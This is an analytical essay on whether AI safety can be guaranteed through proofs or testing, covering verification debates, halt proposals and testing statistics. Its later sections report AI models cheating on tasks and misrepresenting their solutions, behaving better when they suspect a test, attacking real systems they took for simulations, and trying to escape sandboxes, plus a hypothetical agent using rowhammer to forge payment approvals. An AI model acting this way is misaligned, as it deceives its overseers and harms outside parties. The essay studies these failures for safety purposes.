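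When Soares was ten, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. He says the best mathematicians of 1700 were equally confused. By the age of 20 he no longer was, even though he was a lesser mathematician than they were, because later mathematicians had worked out coherent ideas that he could learn. Soares hoped that MIRI could do something similar for alignment. Yudkowsky compares working on alignment to trying to land on the Moon before anyone has discovered calculus or Newton's laws.

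The 2013 work on successors had the same purpose. Yudkowsky wrote that its agents were very unlike a realistic AI, and compared them to a program that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Someone who can't describe that program, even in theory, must be confused about chess, although describing it isn't enough to build a real chess computer.

One commenter on the 2013 draft questioned whether it simplified the right thing. The commenter argued that a self-improving AI could equally resemble the Chinese economy, or a chess program that adjusts its own scoring, and that if there were ten billion equally likely models, work on any one of them would probably be useless. Yudkowsky replied that a first attempt at a formal model lets people state exactly what it can't do, and that he would welcome a similar paper about economies. The commenter's worry looks stronger now that the leading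 AI systems are neural networks, which don't choose their successors by proving theorems. That is a reason to doubt that the research was useful, but it doesn't suggest that MIRI was demanding a proof.

MIRI wanted people to understand powerful AI well enough to trust it without a proof, much as someone who understands how a bridge carries its load has good reason to trust that it will stand. Soares expected AGI built on the principles of 2018 to be too opaque to align in practice. He hoped to find another way of building powerful AI, designed from the start so that people could see how it worked. By 2020 MIRI's leaders no longer expected to achieve this in time.

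### A halt until alignment is solved

MIRI now says the only reasonable response is to stop AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is less sweeping. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing AI, but anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research that makes AI training more efficient, because better methods would let developers do more within the limits.

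Scher and colleagues expect that the halt could last decades. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for a halt, which would delay benefits and carry some risk of authoritarian abuse. The longer 2025 version of their proposal adds that even a quick solution to alignment would leave other problems to solve during a halt, such as the extreme power that an aligned superintelligence could give whoever controlled it.

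Großmann argues that alignment is a continuing task, and objects that MIRI treats it as a problem people can solve once and for all before safely resuming development. If so, waiting for a solution that may never come could delay measures that societies already need, such as monitoring AI's effects and making institutions more resilient.

MIRI's wording does invite this reading, and Großmann is right that a single solution would not settle the matter for good. A method that worked for one superintelligence might fail for the next, so governments would need to judge each new system separately, as aviation regulators do with new aircraft. But MIRI's demand is compatible with this correction, because governments could replace the ban with a licensing system once developers had a method good enough to license. Yudkowsky's 2022 standard also avoids most of the difficulties Großmann raises about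 changing and conflicting values, because nearly everyone wants there to be survivors.

Whether the worry about delay is justified depends on what people do in the meantime. A halt would itself be an immediate measure, and governments could strengthen institutions while it lasted. But if governments reject one, campaigners who treat everything else as secondary might delay more modest protections.

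A less obvious weakness of MIRI's demand is that it includes no way to recognise a solution. The *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could correctly identify adequate solutions. More time might help, but a halt would also deprive researchers of stronger systems to study, which Leike's approach relies on. A halt would remove the shortage of time but not the need to succeed on the first critical try. *AGI Ruin* treats these as separate dangers, either of which would threaten humanity on its own.

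### What follows if alignment is unsolvable

If nobody can solve alignment, the condition for ending the halt MIRI demands would never be met. Whether the demand would still make sense depends on which kind of impossibility turns out to be true.

MIRI never asked for a proof that a superintelligence is aligned, so its demand could still be met even if such a proof is impossible. Strong evidence and a good understanding of the system could be enough. For the same reason, the theorem that no single procedure can check every AI system does not affect the demand.

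If no aligned superintelligence can exist, or people could never find one, "until" effectively means "never". MIRI's reasons for a halt would then be stronger, because any superintelligence people could build would be misaligned. Christiano, whom Yampolskiy quotes, suggests that discovering this would make it easier to agree not to build dangerous systems, since nobody wants an unaligned AI.

A permanent halt, however, would give up the benefits of superintelligence, which a temporary halt only postpones. Soares wrote in 2018 that never building AGI, and so never realising humanity's potential, would be a tragedy comparable on an astronomical scale to AGI wiping people out. Someone who agrees with him can still prefer a permanent halt, because it at least spares everyone now alive, but can't regard it as a good outcome.

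A permanent halt would also be harder to maintain. If the agreement had even a small chance of breaking down each year, it would almost certainly break down eventually, unless governments kept reducing that chance. They would have to do so while better methods let people train dangerous systems with fewer chips. Yudkowsky similarly wrote in 2022 that restraint by the leading developers would only gain time unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

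The hardest case is one where people could build an aligned superintelligence but could never tell that it was aligned. Nothing would then justify ending the halt, even though some developer might already have a safe design. Ending it would mean accepting an unknown risk, and Yudkowsky's threshold would not help, because nobody could tell whether a system met it.

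## Whether a proof about a program holds in the world

Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs because no adversary, however clever, can break a theorem. But a theorem about a computer is about a mathematical description of it, and an adversary attacks the computer itself. Supporters of guarantees think people can make the description accurate enough for the theorem to hold for the real computer. Critics mostly doubt this, at least for the dangers that worry people most. Computer scientists had a similar argument about ordinary software decades ago.

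### The dispute over program verification

In the 1970s, some computer scientists hoped that programmers would one day routinely prove their programs correct. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that such proofs would never give anyone much confidence in software. Mathematicians often make mistakes. For example, Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw. Other mathematicians catch such errors because they read a proof, retell it, generalise it and use it in their own work, but nobody would do this for a 20,000-line proof about a 300-line program.

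This argument is much weaker now that a small checking program can confirm that each step of a proof follows, however dull the proof. De Millo and colleagues predicted that for a real program "the message will never read 'VERIFIED'", but seL4, an operating system's core, or kernel, now has machine-checked proofs for three families of processor. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, recalls that the editor of a collection of classic papers relayed a colleague's complaint of overreach.

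Other parts of the paper have lasted better. People start with an informal idea of what a program should do, and no proof covers the step from that idea to a formal specification. The French national railway's payroll used more than 3,000 pay rates, and somebody had to specify each one correctly. De Millo and colleagues also feared that people would remove safeguards from anything they had proved correct. The designers of Euclid, a language for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling errors, reasoning that verified programs should not produce any. The village with the solar battery would make the same mistake if it removed the heat monitor because it had a proof about the gate.

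Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, went further and said that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". The argument runs roughly like this:

1. An algorithm is an abstract object, so people can prove things about it conclusively.
2. A running program is part of a physical system.
3. People can learn how a physical system behaves only from experience, which is never conclusive.
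4. Therefore no proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

Ten computer scientists replied in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989) that the article was ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous, and denied that their field aimed at absolute guarantees. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had aimed at them. Hoare wrote in 1969 that people can in principle work out all the consequences of running a program from its text "by means of purely deductive reasoning".

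The logician Jon Barwise thought that Fetzer clearly distinguished a computer from a mathematical model of it, but that defenders of verification sometimes confused the two. His paper *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* explains that a proof about the model is possible, and is as useful as the model is accurate. No one can strictly prove how the physical machine will behave, but no one can strictly prove that a bridge will stand either, and engineers still use mathematics to build bridges. Paulson (2025) replies similarly in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that physicists prove theorems about models of planets and black holes. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who believes verification makes testing unnecessary.

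By this point the two sides hardly disagreed about the facts. A proof establishes that a machine will behave in a certain way if it matches a certain description, so the proof's practical value depends on how often the machine matches. Barwise thought models of computers were better than most because people build computers and understand them well. He worried much more about models of a computer's surroundings, which have to include what users believe, want and can do. He called modelling the computer or the solar system "a piece of cake" by comparison.

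Models of computers can still go wrong in small ways. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) mentions a search routine in Java's standard library that had a bug for nine years. The routine found the middle of a sorted list by adding the positions of its two ends and halving the sum. Java's ordinary whole numbers stop at 2,147,483,647, so in a very long list the sum could overflow and become negative. A proof that assumed whole numbers have no upper limit would have missed the bug, but one that included Java's limit would have exposed it, so a better model can prevent this kind of mistake.

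### "Provably secure" encryption

Cryptographers call some encryption systems "provably secure". In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then led MIRI, used these systems to explain why proofs can't guarantee that an AI is safe. His main example, in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, is a system that Michael Rabin published in 1979.

Rabin's system uses a public number n, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message, the sender writes it as a number, squares it, and keeps the remainder after division by n. Anyone who knows the primes can reverse this. Rabin proved that anyone who can reverse it without knowing the primes can also find the primes.

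If n = 77, we can choose the number 10, whose square, 100, leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. We then ask the supposed code-breaker for a number whose square also leaves 23. Suppose the answer is 32. The difference between 32 and 10 is 22, and the largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11, one of the secret primes. Some other answers, such as 10 itself, don't help, but a few attempts will nearly always succeed. Breaking the code is therefore at least as hard as factoring n.

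The proof is correct, but the system can still fail, because nobody has proved that factoring is hard and the formal definition of security may leave out something an attacker can do. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker might trick the owner of the primes into decrypting a number the attacker chose. The attacker could then send 23, get back 32, and find the prime 11. The proof that the system is secure against attackers who can't get numbers decrypted uses the same calculation. Attackers have also learned secrets from error messages and from the power a computer uses while it decrypts.

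The proof itself may also be wrong. In 2007 researchers published a digital signature scheme with a four-page proof of security. Two years later others showed that the proof contained an error and the scheme was easy to break. Proof-checking software is good at catching such errors, but it doesn't help if factoring turns out to be easy or if the definition of security leaves something out.

MIRI concluded that a proof would add confidence but not give certainty. It also said that a self-improving AI would definitely fail without a proof. Its present leaders make a weaker claim and reject proof as a requirement.

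### Memory that changes without permission

Most computers keep the data they are working on in DRAM chips, which store bits in rows of tiny cells. A program that reads one row many times in quick succession can change bits in the next row. Mutlu and Kim (2019), in *RowHammer*, trace this effect to electrical interference between cells and report that the same bits flip consistently. In 2015, researchers at Google's Project Zero used the effect to give an ordinary program the powers of the operating system's kernel. *SoK* (2022), a survey of such attacks, notes that they can break the barriers between programs' memories even when the software has no flaw. Newer chips are more vulnerable because their cells are closer together.

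The proofs about seL4 cover its rules for which programs may access what, but they assume that memory changes only when software writes to it. According to seL4's security policy, this assumption is fundamental to the proofs, and rowhammer may violate it.

Suppose the company runs its payment gate on the same computer as the invoice agent. The gate stores a 1 in memory for each approved payment and a 0 for each unapproved one. The agent writes a program that does nothing but read a neighbouring row of memory until one of the 0s becomes a 1. The gate then finds a matching approval on file and lets the payment through, as it was proved to do.

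The company had estimated that the gate's hardware would fail at most once in a million years. That estimate may be reasonable for accidents, but it doesn't cover failures that the agent causes on purpose. The company can reduce the danger by moving the gate to a computer whose memory the agent can't reach, though engineers would have to confirm by inspection that the two computers are separate.

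### Models of bodies, minds and machines

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that such gaps would prevent researchers from proving AI safe from the most serious threats, at least in the near term. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers had used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but nobody had proved that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and one analysis attributed about a fifth of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

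Dickson thinks biology is much harder to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, one might have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate data about the body's starting state, and a map of just one-millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes. A proof that a chatbot's answers never mislead anyone would require a model of everyone who might read them. Dickson argues that engineers' models of complicated systems give estimates, and that it is misleading to call an estimate a guarantee.

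His last objection applies more to Tegmark and Omohundro's boldest claims than to the guaranteed-safe design, which openly offers bounds relative to a model. One reader also complained that Dickson had made the DNA proposal sound much harder than it was. Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and checking an order against a list of known pathogens doesn't require simulating a body. But a synthesiser that only did this could still make a dangerous virus that wasn't on the list.

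Omohundro replied that people don't have to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones with verification in mind. He also thinks physics is understood well enough. He says known laws predict the results of every experiment at energies below 10^11 electronvolts in weak gravity. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts, so an adversary would find it very hard to get outside the range in which the laws hold.

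Other commenters answered that people can know the laws without being able to work out their consequences. One said that a person who knew only particle physics could not predict how water freezes under pressure. Omohundro pointed out that a proof doesn't always need a simulation. Suppose a weight on a frictionless spring has 2 joules of energy, and the spring pulls it back with a force of 100 newtons for every metre of stretch. At a distance of x metres from the weight's resting point, the spring stores 50x² joules. The stored energy can't exceed 2 joules, so the weight never moves more than 20 centimetres from that point, however long it swings.

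This is a good answer for simple machines. The proofs about the payment and battery gates work similarly, since each relies on one fact that stays true whatever the neural network does. But nobody has found such a fact that would show that a virus is harmless. Omohundro accepts that the behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict in detail, and proposes to prove that they stay within set limits.

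Omohundro also pointed to the world's five million bridges, most of which stand because engineers follow well-tested rules. An AI could design a bridge and prove that its design follows them. A critic replied that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that follows every rule and still falls down. Omohundro agreed that present engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and wants much stricter standards. But people can only write rules against failures they have thought of, and a superintelligent designer might know of others.

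The same discussion turned to the container ship that lost power in 2024 and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. One commenter asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power, since a model based on fundamental physics would be impossibly complicated and circuit diagrams don't represent power failures. Omohundro replied that people can't prevent all physical failures but can put accurate bounds on how likely they are. This is sensible, but the failure rates behind such bounds have to come from experience, as Fetzer's argument implies.

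### Secure programs and harmless programs

Even a perfect model of a computer would not show that the programs on it were harmless to everything else. Another commenter, who strongly supports verified software, explained why. A programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, which are facts about the program itself. But suppose an old database server somewhere on the internet has an undiscovered bug that a certain series of ordinary requests triggers. To prove that the program will never send that series, the programmer would need to know about the server and its bug, and about every other system the program might affect. Requiring that the program never affect anything would be easy to state but would make the program useless.

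Omohundro's plan avoids part of this difficulty, because he mainly wants to protect infrastructure from attack. If the database's owner proves that no series of requests can damage it, other programmers don't have to prove that their programs are harmless to it. The proof then covers one known system instead of every program that might contact it.

This works for things that people can rebuild, such as a database, but they can't redesign the human immune system so that a proof applies to it. Rebuilding everything else would take time, and Omohundro expects society to do it only after large attacks by AI. A commenter added that a misaligned AGI could build its own hidden factories, beyond the reach of any verified infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem.

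### When the argument for safety may be wrong

Suppose a developer proves that, according to its world model, a new AI system has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster. Ord and colleagues argue that nobody should simply adopt that figure, because it is the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A that the argument is sound. The actual probability is then

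P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term covers the case in which the argument is sound, and the second the case in which it is flawed. Suppose the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster if there is a flaw is 10 per cent. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001

The risk is about one in ten thousand, 100,000 times the proven figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the proven figure to one in a trillion would not noticeably reduce the risk.

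The 10 per cent is a guess, and the result changes in proportion to it. Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand in their example, which gives a total risk of about one in a million. A higher figure seems right for an AI that might be hostile, because it could look for the flaw and exploit it.

An error in the argument could also mean that the true risk is lower than the proven one, but a risk of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that, because no argument is certain, this reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as risky. People have described several plausible ways for a superintelligence to destroy the world.

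A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. One safety analysis for a particle collider used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent. Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only observe a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so the flaw did no harm in this case.

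Ord and colleagues separate three ways an argument can fail: the theory may be inadequate, the model built from it may be inadequate, or the calculations may be wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. The explosion was 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the relevant theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

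Machine-checked proofs nearly eliminate errors in calculation. Suppose the one-in-a-thousand doubt consists of 1 in 10,000 for the theory, 6 in 10,000 for the model and 3 in 10,000 for the calculations. Removing the calculation errors reduces the total risk by about 30%, a much smaller improvement than the word "proof" might suggest.

Mathematical results are often true even when their proofs are wrong. Gwern's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, as saying that most new results were true although perhaps half of their proofs were wrong. Mathematicians seem to have good instincts about which statements are true. Relying on such instincts for long technical claims about software would be unwise, so checking those proofs is still worthwhile.

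A second argument can reduce the risk much further if it is independent of the first. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the same 10 per cent chance of disaster if both are flawed, the risk falls to about one in ten million. But two proofs based on the same world model are not independent, because a mistake in the model could invalidate both. The bank's daily limit on transfers is a better second safeguard for the invoice company, since it still works if the proof about the payment gate is wrong.

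### What a proof still buys

Before seL4 was verified, anyone who wanted to trust it would have had to examine many thousands of lines of code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* now lists the few things that must still be trusted. On ARM processors, for example, these include the hardware and about 340 lines of low-level code that the proof assumes to be correct. People can examine each assumption separately, and when they learn of an attack like rowhammer, they can see which one it breaks.

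Researchers who tested CompCert, a verified compiler, found bugs only in the parts that nobody had verified, and Paulson says the evidence suggests that people don't find bugs in verified code. The developers of seL4 still test the code they have only assumed to be correct, and they test verified code to check that it does what they intended.

The number of assumptions matters less than how hard they are to check. "The hardware works correctly" is a single assumption, but it is hard to check because it covers flaws as obscure as rowhammer. The company with the payment gate has to assume that its record of approvals is reliable, that two computers are properly separated, and that there is no other route to the bank. Engineers can check all of these much more easily than they can understand the neural network that runs the agent.

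A proof about a superintelligence acting freely in the world might also rest on only a few assumptions, but one of them would be that the world model covers everything the system could do to people. Checking that assumption could be as hard as finding out whether the system was safe in the first place, in which case the proof would help very little.

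## How much testing can show

A developer who has no proof that a system is safe can still run it many times and count the failures. If there are none, simple statistics gives an upper limit on its failure rate, as long as the trials resemble real use and the system doesn't behave differently when tested. Both conditions are hard to meet with current AI models.

### The limit that a clean record supports

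Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases. It gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly ask how large p could be before a clean record became a 5 per cent fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

After n trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate p is below about 3/n. If the rate were higher, fewer than one series of n trials in twenty would be free of failures. The limit comes from setting the chance of n clean trials, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. A single failure in the n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

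The invoice company's 10,000 clean trials gave it a limit of 3 in 10,000. The table shows how much testing the company would need for other limits if it ran one copy of its agent day and night.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at one minute per trial | Time at ten hours per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 weeks | 34 years |
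| 1 in a million | 3 million | 6 years | 3,400 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years | 3.4 million years |

Requiring a failure rate as low as one in a billion can be reasonable because, as Großmann points out, even a very small failure rate produces many failures in a system that people use millions of times. An AI system that made a million important decisions a day and got one in a billion disastrously wrong would have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster within 1,000 days.

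### Very high reliability

Aircraft regulators and designers wanted the chance of a failure in flight software to be between one in ten million and one in a billion for a flight of one to ten hours. In 1993, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that nobody could show by testing that software was this reliable. Software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours runs for an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy would wait an average of more than a million years to see the first failure, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years.

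Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating from the trend can still take far too long. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure on each input was 98 per cent after the first repair and less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be good enough after 23 repairs, but by then bugs would be so rare that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, finding the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

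Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take the majority output. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independent versions would have. Testing can expose shared faults this common, but not rare ones. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal nothing, though the true risk could be hundreds of times what it would be if they failed independently.

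It is widely accepted that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate through statistical testing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the difficulty is recognised even in IEC 61508, an international safety standard that recommends statistical testing.

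AI developers have some advantages over aircraft engineers because they can easily copy a model and often run it faster than real time. With 10,000 copies, three billion one-minute trials would take about seven months, but the same number of ten-hour trials would take about 340 years. A person or program would also have to judge every result.

Butler and Finelli add that experiments can't show that formal verification produces ultra-reliable software either, so the limits of testing favour proof less than they might seem to. People have to choose between methods by extrapolating from less reliable systems or by using arguments that don't rest on experiments.

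The main obstacle to testing a superintelligence is that each trial would have to give it a real opportunity to take over the world. Five clean trials would be enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the system met Yudkowsky's 50 per cent threshold, and about 42 would establish Greenblatt's 7 per cent. But a trial whose failure people could survive would not include that opportunity, so the value of testing depends on how well results from survivable trials predict what a superintelligence would do when it could take over.

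### Trials that differ from real use

The bound covers only cases like the ones the testers sampled. If the company draws its 10,000 invoices from just 100 suppliers, and the agent's mistakes depend mostly on the supplier's layout, it has effectively run about 100 trials, and the bound is closer to 3 in 100. Fraudsters also tailor what they send. If one email in 10,000 fools the agent, a fraudster who keeps rewording an email has a 63 per cent chance of success within 10,000 attempts, and a higher chance if they can learn from the failures.

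*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's score on single tries can overstate how consistently it gets questions right. The study gave 18 models 544 questions, in families of four close variants, that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Someone who relies on a model all day needs the second figure. Part of the gap between the two figures is simple arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get four independent questions all right only 89 per cent of the time.

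Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so a tester who used only text would have thought the models performed much better. The exam itself is biased towards making models look worse, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail at easy questions in general.

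The bound also applies only to one fixed version of a system. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 3 in 10,000, and its developers respond to each failed test with a change that doesn't lower it. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of passing 10,000 trials by luck, so after 14 versions it is more likely than not that at least one has passed. Developers can guard against this by counting every attempt, including the failed ones.

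Testers also have to notice the failures. If they miss half, the limit doubles to 6/n. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for incidents in which its models had got into outside systems, and found three. In August it found a fourth, among records that the first search had missed. A much wider search of 481 million records then found the same four and nothing else as serious, which is reassuring if the search program can detect such incidents.

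### Models that suspect a test

AI models increasingly recognise tests. If a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects one, only the trials it doesn't suspect provide any evidence. If it suspects none of them, 10,000 trials without a failure put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 3 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. If it suspects 90 per cent of them, only 1,000 trials count, and the limit rises to about 3 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the trials set no limit.

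In November 2026, the blogger peralice gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. A tester who used only the prompt with the line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five.

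peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come mainly from one task. The post also describes how easily a tester can be too generous. Fable 5.2 cheated so little on most of a larger set of tasks that the author first took the remaining reports of cheating for errors in the grading. On closer inspection, the model had claimed that its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, which hid what the solutions were really doing.

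Anthropic looks for test awareness inside its models as well as in what they write. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company's investigators examined internal readouts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the audits, they linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the belief made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

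Even if awareness of being tested had improved the model's behaviour in every audit where the readouts detected it, the other 57 per cent would still be informative, and 10,000 clean audits would put an upper limit of about 5 in 10,000 on the failure rate. That loss of precision would be tolerable, but the readouts may also miss some awareness. There is some evidence that awareness can make a model look safer than it is. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused more harmful requests on safety tests.

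Developers could avoid the problem by monitoring models in real use, where there is no test to recognise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) regards such monitoring as essential because alignment is not solved. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening. Monitoring also comes too late for a failure that people can't survive.

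### Models that take the real world for a test

The opposite mistake has already done harm. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In a separate test, AISI allowed internet access on purpose. Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in ways that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs of that test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

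In the most serious of the four incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and explained away signs that it was not. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies rated 79 per cent of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly stated this for only about 1 per cent of its actions.

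The researchers also restarted the model from just before it committed to the attack and gave it stronger evidence that the target was real. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead with the attack about as often as before. Adding a line that said outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from attacking by the original route, though in 22 per cent of runs it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

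Other models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7, for example, recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise. Clearer evidence that the company was real had no effect on its behaviour, but a notice forbidding access greatly reduced its attacks.

For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI reran the institute's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

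Test awareness can therefore distort results in either direction. A model that thinks someone is judging its conduct may behave better than usual, while one that thinks nothing real is at stake may behave worse. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour in the second case as important evidence of misalignment, even though the model was right that nobody could get hurt. This seems right, because a model that behaves badly whenever it believes it is in a simulation could do real harm if it mistook a real situation for a simulated one.

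Anthropic had audited these models before release without finding signs of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it built one afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. Anthropic warns that the rate is probably lower in ordinary conditions, because its automated auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. At the 82 per cent rate, two runs of the new exercise would have had a 97 per cent chance of exposing the fault, and would have helped far more than running more of the old tests.

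Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did the same in 31 and 33 per cent of runs. Anthropic also set tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it works in. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent, and Mythos 5.1 in none. This is real progress, but seeing no attempts in 150 runs would only show that the rate is below 2 per cent in scenarios like these.

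Tests can also mislead developers about which training works. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for giving up on impossible tasks. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and staff found that version more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

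### Endless hypotheses

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks that even tests no model could recognise would leave a deeper problem. Arvan wrote the Scientific American article about an AI that tells the truth only until it gains power. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A large neural network could have learned any of an endless number of rules for how to behave.
2. People can observe its behaviour in only a finite number of cases.
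3. Endlessly many rules fit any finite set of observations, and many of them lead to disaster in some case that nobody has observed.
4. Therefore no amount of testing can show that the network has learned the rule people wanted.

The argument draws on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A stone is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue.

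One reply is that all science has this problem. No experiment rules out every alternative, yet people reasonably expect the next emerald to be green. The argument shows that tests can't make anyone certain, much as Agarwal's theorem does for auditors who can only try inputs. It leaves open whether tests can justify confidence.

The 3/n bound also holds whichever rule the network has learned. If a rule causes trouble in 1 per cent of the company's invoices, 1,000 random trials will almost certainly reveal the trouble. The endless number of possible rules is a problem only when the system will face situations unlike any in the sample. For a superintelligence, the most important such situation is having enough power to overcome people, and nobody can safely create that situation for a test.

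An adaptive system differs from emeralds in this respect. Nobody knows of anything that could turn emeralds blue on a particular date, but there are good reasons why an AI might change its behaviour once it is in use or has gained power. It may be able to tell that its situation has changed, and it may then gain from acting differently.

Machines much simpler than AI systems have behaved differently when tested. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. More tests in the same laboratories would not have exposed this. Researchers noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, but an AI could learn to recognise tests and behave differently during them without anyone intending it.

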